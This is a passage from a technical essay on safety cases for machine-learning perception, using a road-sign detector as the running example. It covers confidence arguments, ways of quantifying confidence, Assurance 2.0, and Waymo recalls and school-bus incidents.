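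A result like this would be enough to reject the generator, but accepting it takes more work. Suppose the miss rates are equal and the two versions disagree on 10 of the 100 signs. The 95% interval for the difference is then about six percentage points either way, so the miss rate could still be noticeably higher in real rain. To narrow the interval to two points either way, with the same rate of disagreement, the team would need about 960 signs. It should also decide before the test how large a difference it can tolerate, because a team facing a deadline will tend to judge almost any result tolerable.

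To check the development data, the team trains one detector with the generated pictures and one without them, repeats this with several random seeds, and tests all the detectors in real heavy rain. If the generated pictures don't improve the results, they have filled cells in the grid without helping the detector.

All of this requires real pictures of heavy rain, which the team lacked in the first place. Once it has some, it probably shouldn't rely on generated pictures for a claim about heavy rain as a whole, because 59 independent approaches to real signs, all successful, would directly support a pass rate of at least 95%. But heavy rain accounts for 432 of the 1,728 cells, and 59 approaches in each would come to 25,488. The team can instead use a modest set of real pictures to check whether the generator is any good, then use the generator to supply the combinations that the team will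 never photograph. A smaller deficit would remain, because a generator that is good at ordinary heavy rain may not be good at heavy rain with glare and a damaged sign.

### Confidence arguments in AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

Assurance claim points are central to the data stage of AMLAS. The claim that the model satisfies its safety requirements has the three datasets as context, and Hawkins and colleagues attach the whole data argument at that point. G3.1, the claim that the data are sufficient, is therefore the top of a confidence argument. This argument gives reasons to trust the model and the test results, but it is not meant to show by itself that the vehicle is safe.

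The guidance also requires teams that use simulated data to justify, in the data generation log, that the simulated conditions are "a sufficient reflection of reality". During validation, they must identify the gaps between the simulation and the real world and show that these do not materially affect safety. In effect, they are identifying assurance deficits and arguing that they are acceptable. Teams should also record the simulator's configuration, and the simulator may need its own approval process.

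But the AMLAS diagram for data has no boxes for those two claims. It covers whether the data requirements are sufficient and whether the data satisfy them, both of which belong to "credible support exists". A team can fill in every box and still leave the doubts about its generated rain in an appendix to the validation results. Adding a goal for remaining deficits under G3.1 would be a small change that would put the doubts where a reviewer will see them. In the 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues suggest confidence arguments for the descriptions of the system and its environment as well, but leave them out of the diagram to keep it clear.

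Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the assurance argument's context, the categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and the evaluation of the finished argument. An annex of ISO's August 2024 draft gives examples of assurance claim points, one each for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. Annex B of the published edition, on example argument structures, is informative, so a manufacturer can conform to the specification without following the annex.

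*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* applies the three kinds of claim point to a pedestrian detector, and one of its remedies is worth copying. Nobody can define exactly what counts as a pedestrian in an image, which leaves a deficit in the evidence that the input space is well defined. The suggested response is to require the function to detect every obstacle, human or not, so that the vehicle no longer depends on the missing definition. (This wouldn't work for road signs, because the vehicle has to know which sign it is looking at.)

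### Weak points of the pattern

The team seems to need to know how the detector behaves in real heavy rain before it can say that counter-evidence is unlikely, but the deficit exists because the team does not know this.

The insulin-pump example suggests a partial answer. The word processor had many other users who would probably have noticed a fault and complained, so the absence of complaints means something. Suppose the road-sign team puts the chance that its detector fails in real heavy rain at 10%. If a trial fleet has driven through enough storms to have a 90% chance of reporting such a failure, and it has reported none, the chance falls to

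$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1\%.$$

If the fleet stayed in the garage on wet days, it would have reported nothing in either case, and the chance is still 10%. "No reports of problems" is a good argument only when somebody was in a position to report them. Experience with the same generator on earlier detectors could help in a similar way. Without such evidence, a claim that counter-evidence is unlikely has no support, and reviewers should insist on the sensitivity argument instead. That argument doesn't require the missing knowledge, because the team can assume the worst about the rain and check whether the vehicle is still safe.

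The pattern also covers only the deficits that somebody has identified. A careful team that finds thirty has more to justify, and a much longer and more worrying document, than a careless team that finds two. If a team finds none, it has nothing to accept and the third claim is automatically true. The argument then depends entirely on the second claim, that the team has identified the deficits. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues say little about how to support that claim beyond a systematic search for weaknesses at each claim point. The attribute list has the same problem, since a list of doubts can't be used to show its own completeness any more than a list of weather conditions can.

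Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, organise the search for doubts around "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater suggests that the claim is false, such as a stop sign that the detector missed in a storm. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that the generator never draws drops on the lens. They also suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim, and they held two workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters in their own argument templates. Giving somebody the job of finding doubts is better than leaving it to the people who would have to answer them, though it still finds only the doubts that the participants can think of.

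Deficits can also add up. A team might accept twenty of them because each has only a 1% chance of undermining the safety case. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 18%.

Lines of argument in a safety case are often not independent, because several can share the same assurance deficit. For example, generated images of rain may support the count of images in each cell, the internal test used to select the model, and the verification result. If the generator does not represent rain accurately, all three fail together as reasons to believe that the detector works in heavy rain. The verification result therefore cannot prove that the argument has low sensitivity to the generator, because the result also depends on the generator.

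Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend looking for shared deficits across the whole confidence argument. One practical way to do this is to assume the worst about a deficit, cross out all the evidence that depends on it, and check what remains. In the road-sign example, crossing out the generated pictures of heavy rain leaves only the few real ones the team started with, which it had already judged insufficient.

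## Whether confidence can be measured

Two reviewers can read the same confidence argument about generated rain and have very different levels of confidence in it. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to grade that confidence, usually with a number. A trustworthy grade would help a team decide which doubt to work on first and when it has enough data.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

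Subjective logic is an extension of probability that has a separate place for "I don't know". An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, apply it to test results. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

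The 2 is a conventional choice that keeps a handful of tests from producing near certainty. With no tests at all, $u$ is 1.

If the road-sign detector finds 59 stop signs out of 59, belief is $59/61$, or 0.97, and uncertainty is 0.03. If the reviewer doubts that the test pictures represent British roads, subjective logic discounts the belief from the test. For example, if the reviewer's belief that the pictures are representative is 0.7, the belief from the test falls to $0.7 \times 0.97 = 0.68$, and uncertainty rises to 0.32.

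Each opinion corresponds to a probability distribution for the detector's true success rate, so these figures can be converted back into a number of tests and the probability that the detector meets the 5% limit on misses.

| Trust in the dataset | Belief | Equivalent number of successes | Probability that the miss rate is under 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 59 | 95% |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 45 | 91% |
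| 0.9 | 0.87 | 13 | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 4 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2 | 14% |

At a trust of 0.7, even a million successes would count as fewer than five. The result depends almost entirely on the trust figure, which the 59 tests do not supply.

Herd and Burton suggest using coverage, the share of listed combinations that the dataset contains. For the road signs, the result depends heavily on which combinations are counted. The set of 25 images described earlier covers all 183 pairs of levels, which gives a trust of about 0.99, but only 25 of the 1,728 cells, which gives a trust of about 0.01. Neither figure reflects dirty lenses, because they aren't on the list.

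In Herd and Burton's own experiment, a network recognised 470 of 480 German construction signs, or 98%. Allowing for sample size and for errors in the network's output probabilities lowered the bottom of the 95% interval to 94%. Herd and Burton then tried a range of assumed coverage values without measuring the real one. The bottom of the interval stayed at 94% with 99.999% coverage but dropped to 70% with 90% coverage.

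Confidence values can also come from an expert's verbal judgement. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) converts the judgement that some assumptions about the camera and the weather are "very likely true with high confidence" into a belief of 0.874, a disbelief of 0.051 and an uncertainty of 0.075. The three decimal places come from the conversion scale, not from any additional knowledge about the camera.

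### Which doubts have a size

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* helps explain why the 0.97 and the 0.7 are such different numbers. It borrows four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. The examples in the last column apply them to the road-sign data.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance events in the world | Whether a lorry hides the next sign |
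| 2 | How strongly the evidence supports a claim, as in a confidence interval | The miss rate after 59 tests |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | Whether German roads and generated rain can stand in for British ones |
| 4 | Whether anyone knows how the situation is structured | Whether the six listed features are the ones that matter |

Sampling error is at level 2, where statistics works well. Subjective probabilities may still be useful at level 3. At level 4, people can no longer give reliable numbers, though they may be able to rank their knowledge. An engineer could reasonably be more confident that a list of attributes is complete for a warehouse than for country lanes, without being able to say that the first list is 0.9 complete and the second 0.6.

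The paper places the uncertainty in defining a pedestrian detector's input space at level 4. It recommends the rule of detecting every obstacle, a more restricted environment and continued observation in use, all of which reduce the uncertainty without measuring it. Discounting by 0.7 puts a number on uncertainty without reducing it, because it enters a doubt from level 3 or 4 into a formula as if it belonged at level 2.

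### The NASA review

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examined twelve proposals. Five used Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities along a diagram of dependent claims. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory (a relative of subjective logic) or similar methods, and one used weighted averages.

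For each of the twelve proposals, they tried to reproduce the original worked example, then changed its inputs to see whether the result still made sense. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that nobody could blame an implausible result on a strange choice of settings. They found implausible results for nine proposals. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example they couldn't usefully modify.

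In one Bayesian network, confidence that a system was safe depended very little on whether the list of hazards was complete. The network modelled the argument that the system was safe because its developers had eliminated the identified hazards. With 99.9% confidence that the list was complete, confidence in safety was 90.0%. With 0.1% confidence, which means that hazards were almost certainly missing, it was still 86.4%.

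Another method allowed good evidence to hide bad evidence. In an argument covering 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway replaced the favourable evidence about one hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence, and the score for the whole system fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.08. A road-sign team using such a method could hide a failure in heavy rain by dividing dry weather into more cells.

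The evidence for the methods was thin. Most of the papers offered a single example with a believable answer. One method was tested in an experiment with 31 master's students, but the experiment used the same data to set the method's parameters and to assess it. In a survey on another method, 13 of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about it agreed that it would make assessments more accurate.

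Graydon and Holloway concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service. They don't claim that the underlying probability theories are wrong. They also accept that a method with some absurd results could still beat unaided judgement on average, but somebody would have to show it. They propose three tests:

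- Different people who apply the method to the same argument should get similar results.
- Different acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar results.
- Systems with higher confidence should have fewer accidents.

The discounting formula does better than the Bayesian network on the extreme case, because a trust of 0.001 reduces belief to at most 0.001. Herd and colleagues' other method, which they use to combine claims, is less reassuring. Their top claim is that a sign classifier meets its safety requirements. It depends on how well the classifier works when the assumptions about camera and weather hold, and on whether the system copes when they don't. For the second part they enter complete ignorance. The expected value of the top claim nevertheless comes out at 0.98, the same as if the assumptions were certain to hold. Ordinary probability, with the paper's own expected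 values for the parts, would give

$$0.911 \times 0.979 + 0.089 \times 0.5 \approx 0.94.$$

The ignorance does appear in two other figures, as uncertainty rises to 0.092 and the lower end of the interval falls to 0.896, but a manager who saw only the 0.98 would miss it. Herd and colleagues agree with the NASA review that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it computes.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby devised Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of building safety cases. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argue that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. They assess the positive case, the doubts raised against it, and the doubts that remain.

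*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) replies to the NASA review. Bloomfield and Rushby say that all twelve methods gave implausible results, although Graydon and Holloway count nine. They suspect that the methods failed because they had to check whether an argument holds together and grade its strength at the same time. Assurance 2.0 first checks the argument with logic. Every step must be deductive, so that the smaller claims, if true, establish the larger one. An argument counts as "sound" only if it passes this test and rests on good enough evidence, and only sound arguments have their strength graded with a number.

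A step that divides a claim among hazards needs a side-claim that all the hazards are listed. The road-sign argument would need a similar side-claim for its six features. If nobody can support that side-claim, the argument is unsound and confidence in it cannot be calculated, which rules out the 86% result.

This seems an improvement, but it makes completeness depend entirely on a yes-or-no judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that evidence that an accepted method of hazard analysis was performed diligently might be enough to support the side-claim. That may be reasonable for a flight-control computer, the kind of conventional system their paper mainly addresses, but a diligent team analysing a camera for use on open roads can still miss a hazard such as a dirty lens.

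They also grade individual pieces of evidence, and here the method is particularly useful for data claims. One of their measures, due to I. J. Good, compares how likely the evidence $E$ would be if the claim $C$ were true and if it were false:

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

A full count of samples in every cell scores $\log 1 = 0$ as evidence that the list is complete, because the count is equally likely whether or not the list has omissions. If a good detector misses 1% of signs and a bad one misses 10%, a run of 59 successes is about 277 times as likely with the good one, which gives a score of 2.4 using base-10 logarithms. Different miss rates would change that score, but the full count would still score 0.

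Doubts appear in the argument as defeaters, the reasons for disbelief described in the previous section. In Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unanswered defeater counts as unsupported, even if there is a lot of favourable evidence for it. The team can refute the defeater, often with a second defeater, or change the system or the argument. Otherwise, it can accept the defeater as a residual doubt after considering how likely the problem is and how bad the consequences would be. A team that had never compared generated rain with real rain would have to record that doubt and respond in one of these ways.

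Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities for sound arguments, most simply by multiplying the confidence in each part or, more cautiously, by adding up the doubts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on a fragment of a safety case about whether an AI system could help people carry out cyberattacks. The fragment had only seven parts, and 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% in each. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about uncertain future events, but note that an argument with several independent lines of support might need less confidence in each part.

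Multiplication also has the odd consequence that deleting one of the seven parts raises the calculated confidence from 95.2% to 95.9%, because there is one less thing to doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this, and answer that deleting a necessary part makes the argument unsound, so it needs to be repaired and reassessed. They say that the absolute values "carry little significance" and that the purpose of calculating them is to compare arguments. If an actual quantity is needed, they recommend putting it in the claim, for example "the detector misses fewer than 5% of stop signs on this route", and supporting that claim with statistical evidence.

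### True, false or uncertain

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) uses no numbers to express confidence. It treats a claim as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and as uncertain otherwise. For knowledge to count as strong, the evidence must point consistently one way after an active search for counter-evidence, its interpretation must be uncontroversial, its source must be trustworthy (or someone independent must have verified it), and the methods must be recognised or independently scrutinised.

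Hafver and colleagues give the example of a machine learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The top claim is that the tool does as well as an expert inspecting the structure close up. The evidence is that the tool and the experts found cracks at similar rates in the same test photographs, and Hafver and colleagues treat this knowledge as strong for the sake of the example. But experts might find more cracks on site than in photographs. This doubt is unresolved, so the justification for using photographs is uncertain, and so is the top claim. A comparison with physical inspections might help resolve the doubt, but more photographs wouldn't.

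The rule is that if the justification for a step is true, the larger claim takes the value of the argument below it, and if the justification is false or uncertain, the larger claim is uncertain. Good evidence elsewhere therefore cannot compensate for a bad justification, as it wrongly did in the hazard-list example in the NASA review.

A team with weak knowledge about a claim may still treat it as an assumption if it can enforce the claim, or detect when it stops being true and respond. For example, "the lens is clean" could qualify on a vehicle with a dirt sensor. The claim that the six features are the only ones that matter would not qualify, because nobody knows what a sensor should detect.

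The road-sign detector's top claim would then stay uncertain. Hafver and colleagues hold that nobody should accept an argument with remaining uncertainties. Applying that rule strictly would probably mean rejecting any safety case for a camera on an open road. The grade is also coarse, because one small doubt and twenty serious ones give the same result. They mention a way to turn their rule into probabilities but warn against it, because the numbers would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

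### What practitioners do

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety or security cases. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

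Some of their objections were practical. One recent method requires four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three more for each claim above, and an industrial case can have around 500 elements. Some critics worried that a regulator would ask how they had arrived at 86%, or that managers would trust a confidence value simply because it was a number.

The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, and 11 of the 13 critics knew of quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system. The study is therefore good evidence that few practitioners use these methods, but weak evidence about how accurate they are. The evidence for defeaters is more concrete. One participant's organisation tried them after producing several safety cases for its product, and found about 25 problems it had not seen before.

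The newer proposals have not filled the gap that Graydon and Holloway identified. Herd and Burton say that somebody still has to check how well their distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. Barrett and colleagues make the input probabilities more reproducible by having language models play a panel of experts. That addresses the first of the three tests, but repeatable answers can still be wrong, and Graydon and Holloway point out that a method would be perfectly repeatable if it always reported medium confidence.

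### Using a grade to compare

A grade can be useful even if nobody believes its absolute value. In the 59-sign example, with a trust of 0.7, another 59 successful tests on signs from the same source raise the probability of meeting the 5% limit from 23% to 24%. Raising the trust to 0.8, perhaps by showing that the pictures match a sample from British roads, brings it to 33%. The team doesn't need to know whether 0.7 was right, because for any starting trust between 0.6 and 0.8, doubling the tests adds less than two percentage points, while an extra 0.1 of trust adds more than five. Within this model, the team should spend money on better pictures before spending it on more of the same kind.

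Barrett and colleagues similarly propose ranking each defeater, or doubt, by its effect on the calculated confidence and on the soundness of the argument, how likely it is to prove justified, and the effort needed to resolve it. A rough estimate is often enough to choose between checking the generated rain and relabelling the parking signs.

The calculation isn't enough to support a pass mark. Suppose a company will release the detector only if belief reaches 0.9. With 59 successes, a trust of 0.94 passes and a trust of 0.92 fails. No evidence about the dataset could distinguish those two figures, and the person choosing between them may well be under pressure to meet a deadline.

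## Whether the weaker claims still count as safety evidence

Even a company that doesn't trust any confidence score has to decide whether to release its detector. A data claim is useful for that decision if it passes three tests:

1. Could the claim turn out false?
2. Does it add anything to the model's own test results?
3. Would its failure change the decision to deploy?

The third test depends on how much risk the company will accept. In an earlier example, a detector that had passed verification still had a 17% chance of being bad if reviewers had started at even odds, but only a 2% chance if a data argument had convinced them beforehand. A company that accepts at most a 5% chance would release the detector only with the data argument, while one that accepts 20% would release it either way, so the data argument would not change its decision.

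| Claim | Could it turn out false? | Does it add to test results? | Would failure change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data are sufficient | Only if it predicts a result | Yes, if reviewers assess it before testing | Often not |
| Verification data are sufficient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data cover the listed attributes | Yes, by counting | Mainly for verification data | Only if the team has agreed on the consequence |
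| Data cover the listed hazards | Yes, by counting | Mainly for verification data | More often, because each hazard has a stated harm |
| The team knows the remaining gaps | Yes, but often only in use | Yes | Yes, but perhaps too late |
| The remaining gaps are acceptable | Yes, by assuming the worst | Yes | Yes |

The claim about development data is weaker safety evidence than its prominence in AMLAS would suggest. If the claim is only that the data make a good model possible, it can hardly be false. A more specific claim, such as "80,000 images will bring the miss rate down to 5%", may turn out to be wrong, but releasing the detector may still be reasonable if it later passes a demanding verification. Passing is very weak evidence, however, if the verification images turn out to be too easy.

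The claim that the data cover the attribute list easily passes the first test. On the strictest reading of Data Requirement 5, the claim is false in the published example, because 52,000 images can't fill 74,304 cells. But a team that finds an empty cell can exclude it, merge it with another or fill it with generated pictures, as Hawkins's team did for heavy rain, and then carry on. The team could make the claim more useful as evidence by agreeing, before it counts the images, on what will happen if a cell is empty. For example, it could agree that the vehicle won't drive itself in heavy rain until the detector has passed 59 independent approaches to real signs in those conditions.

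### The "4+1" principles

Safety engineers already have a widely used account of what an argument about conventional software has to establish. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly set it out in 2013 as four principles plus one:

1. The software safety requirements address the software's contribution to the system's hazards.
2. The intent of those requirements survives as engineers break them down into detail.
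3. The software satisfies the requirements.
4. Engineers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the software could introduce.
5. The "+1" is that confidence in the other four is in proportion to the software's contribution to risk.

Burton and colleagues (2026) compare current practice for AI with these principles, find that it falls short, and propose extensions.

In conventional software, a reviewer can trace the intent of a requirement into the code. With a trained detector, much of that intent is expressed through images and labels, where it can be lost unnoticed. In the road-sign example, this can happen when a labelling guideline asks for only the visible part of a sign. Data claims therefore matter most for the second principle. They support the fourth much less, because a shortcut is hazardous behaviour that training introduces, and a dataset can meet every stated requirement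 and still contain one.

The example also fits poorly with the "+1". Data Requirement 4 specifies equal numbers of images of every sign, so a parking sign gets as much evidence as a stop sign.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is the best-known critic of safety cases in general. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) is an early statement of her position, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises her main complaints. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. She also argues that they often write the case after the design is finished, too late to influence it, and that they treat it as paperwork.

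This bias can easily affect data arguments. The word "viable" in Data Requirement 5 could be read in two ways, one leaving 1,296 of the 1,728 cells and the other leaving 918. A team hoping to report a complete dataset has an obvious reason to prefer the reading that leaves fewer cells.

Both sides cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* presents the accident as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments but do little to make the system safe. Hawkins cites Haddon-Cave's finding that the aircraft would not have been lost if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. These readings are compatible,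 because a good safety case might have saved the aircraft even if requiring safety cases tends to produce bad ones.

*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) argues that some criticism of safety cases rests on false premises, such as the idea that teams only write them at the end of development, but accepts that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

Leveson has also suggested that a safety case leads regulators to adopt the mindset of the people who present it, when they should be acting as adversaries. In a mailing-list discussion, Peter Ladkin asked why, if this bias is such a big problem, civil aviation's DERs don't suffer from it badly (Ladkin, 2014, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*). DERs are engineers whom the US aviation authority appoints to approve technical data on its behalf, and many of them work for manufacturers. This is a fair challenge,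 but aviation also has detailed rules about what a design must do, whereas a reviewer of road-sign data has far fewer fixed requirements to check against.

Hawkins's own answer is to have developers look for significant challenges while they write the safety case, after adding each level of the argument. Before moving down to the next level, they respond to any they find by rebutting the challenge, changing the system or the argument, adding a confidence argument, adding an argument about how people will operate the system, or arranging monitoring. Independent reviewers look for further challenges, and the search continues after release.

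His example is an insulin pump with three hazards in its log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. One challenge is that the log may be incomplete, and earlier pumps are evidence that it is, because their materials caused allergic reactions. The developers add this hazard to the log and a matching claim to the argument. They also argue that experienced people followed a rigorous process to find the hazards, and they set up a way for users to report new ones.

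The reporting system is the more convincing of the two measures because a user's report can show that something is missing from the log. Describing the process does little to show that the log is complete, since a rigorous process run by experienced people could easily have produced the original log, which omitted allergic reactions. Knowledge of the allergy came from experience with earlier pumps, and the method gave the developers a reason to look for such knowledge and a place to record it. Hawkins has tried the method only on this simplified example and leaves validation on more complex systems to future work, so there is no measurement yet of how much it reduces confirmation bias.

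### When rare events are many

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that covering known cases can bound the risk when there are very many rare cases. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of dangerous surprise on the road, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles. The car then meets a surprise every 1,000 miles. If a team lists 1,000 of these kinds, collects data for all of them and fixes every failure, it has covered its whole list but removed only 1% of the surprises.

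If there were only 1,100 kinds, the same work would leave one surprise per million miles. The team could have the same list, dataset and coverage figure in both cases, even though the remaining danger differs about a thousandfold.

A defender of safety cases can reply that the team can measure the total rate of surprises without knowing their kinds. A million miles of representative driving would produce about 1,000 surprises in the first case and about one in the second. This works when surprises are frequent enough to count, but a limit of one failure per million hours would require the sample sizes calculated earlier. The IBM study that Zhao and colleagues cite also shows that many very rare faults can together add little to the overall failure rate. Whether rare events matter depends on their combined rate, which a coverage figure doesn't include.

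Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard that calls for autonomous products to have a safety case. He objects to treating a covered list as a limit on risk, not to safety cases as such.

### Whether the rest of the system absorbs the gaps

The main argument for the weaker claims is that a detector is only one part of a vehicle. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) treats safety as a property of the whole system and describes technical, human and social lines of defence between a machine learning failure and any harm.

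But if the rest of the vehicle could cope with every stop sign the detector misses, the data claim would fail the third test, because the safety case would not need it. Usually the vehicle's other defences handle only some of the misses, so the team has to show how many, which requires evidence about those defences.

**Restricting the operating domain** is the simplest of these defences, but it works only if the vehicle can tell when it is about to leave the domain. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the robotaxi company Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), shows why this matters. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco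 Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again until late June.

A rule against entering construction zones would not have been enough, because some of the cars didn't recognise the zones. Cars can follow a rule against freeways because they can read their position from a map. A road-sign team that excludes heavy rain is closer to the construction-zone case, unless it relies on something like a weather service to keep its vehicles parked.

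The vehicle also has to respond properly to what it detects. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane it couldn't safely cross but only slow down instead of stopping.

**Redundant sensing** helps to the extent that the second source succeeds when the first one fails. If the camera misses 5% of stop signs, the share that both sources miss is

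$$0.05 \times P(\text{second source misses} \mid \text{camera misses}).$$

If a camera misses 5% of stop signs and a second source independently misses 5%, the two together miss 0.25%. If heavy rain affects both sensors and the second one misses 40% of the signs that the camera misses, the two together miss 2%, eight times as many. A second network trained on the same pictures could do even worse. A map of stop signs is a much better backup for a camera because neither rain nor salt on the lens affects it, but it won't include a sign that workers put up yesterday.

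**Runtime detection** means watching for signs of trouble while the vehicle drives. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor checks one rule, which requires the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In 100 difficult scenarios, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times without any internal warning. The monitor caught 29 of these failures (94%).

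In one of them, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor flagged the loss because it had been tracking the pedestrian, who disappeared from the detector's output without leaving the area. That kind of check can't help with a pedestrian the detector never found.

In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently misclassified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose adding a rule that a true pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". But a monitor on the road can't check that rule, because it has no access to the object's true class. It would need another source of information, or a rule it can check, such as that statues don't walk.

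The 94% is also less impressive than it looks. Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the detector broke the same rule that the monitor enforces, so the experiment mostly measures how well the monitor recognises violations of its own rule. With only 31 failures, the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 99%. The interval for false alarms goes as high as 3.6% of ordinary scenarios, which would mean nearly two needless emergency reactions a day for a car that has 50 such encounters daily.

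A data argument should above all address confident misreadings. A detector that relies on brick walls could misread a no-entry sign with high confidence if the wall behind it looked familiar. A monitor that checks for low confidence or unfamiliar pictures would miss the error. Such monitors can also reject correct detections. SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected thousands of correctly detected pedestrians, most of them in pictures of one road worker.

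### The stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, so any list of hazards for a robotaxi would include stopped school buses. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles of driving in July and was adding about two million a week.

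In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes its cars' failure to keep yielding to school buses to a software change rather than a shortage of school bus pictures. The cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the system sometimes classified a car that was already yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

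On this account, the cars had detected the buses, so more pictures of buses would probably not have helped. Waymo doesn't explain how it developed the new prediction method, so data may still have contributed to it. The 100 million miles were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because all of them came before the release that caused the problem.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and reported 12 citations linked to the behaviour, but no collisions. The Austin school district asked the company to stop operating when children use the buses, a restriction that would have worked whether or not a car could recognise a bus. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo declined because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

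The violations continued, and Austin had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on 12 January, in clear weather and daylight. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

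Here the human safeguard failed. The car stopped and asked for help, as a designer would want an unsure system to do, but it was given the wrong answer and drove past the bus. NTSB doesn't explain why the car needed to ask. The detector may have had trouble with the bus's lights, which could reflect a weakness in the data. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes Waymo as saying that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that the company thought the lights worth studying, but it doesn't establish a cause, and NTSB had not determined one when it published its account in March.

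In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry will assess the fix and determine the causes of the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, although schools close for the summer and not every violation leads to a citation. One would also need to know how many stopped buses the cars had met to calculate a limit on the failure rate.

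The car can still make the wrong decision after it has seen the bus, so having an item on the list and in the dataset is little assurance that the car will handle it safely. But the evidence so far doesn't show that a data argument failed.

### Whether a data argument has ever stopped a deployment

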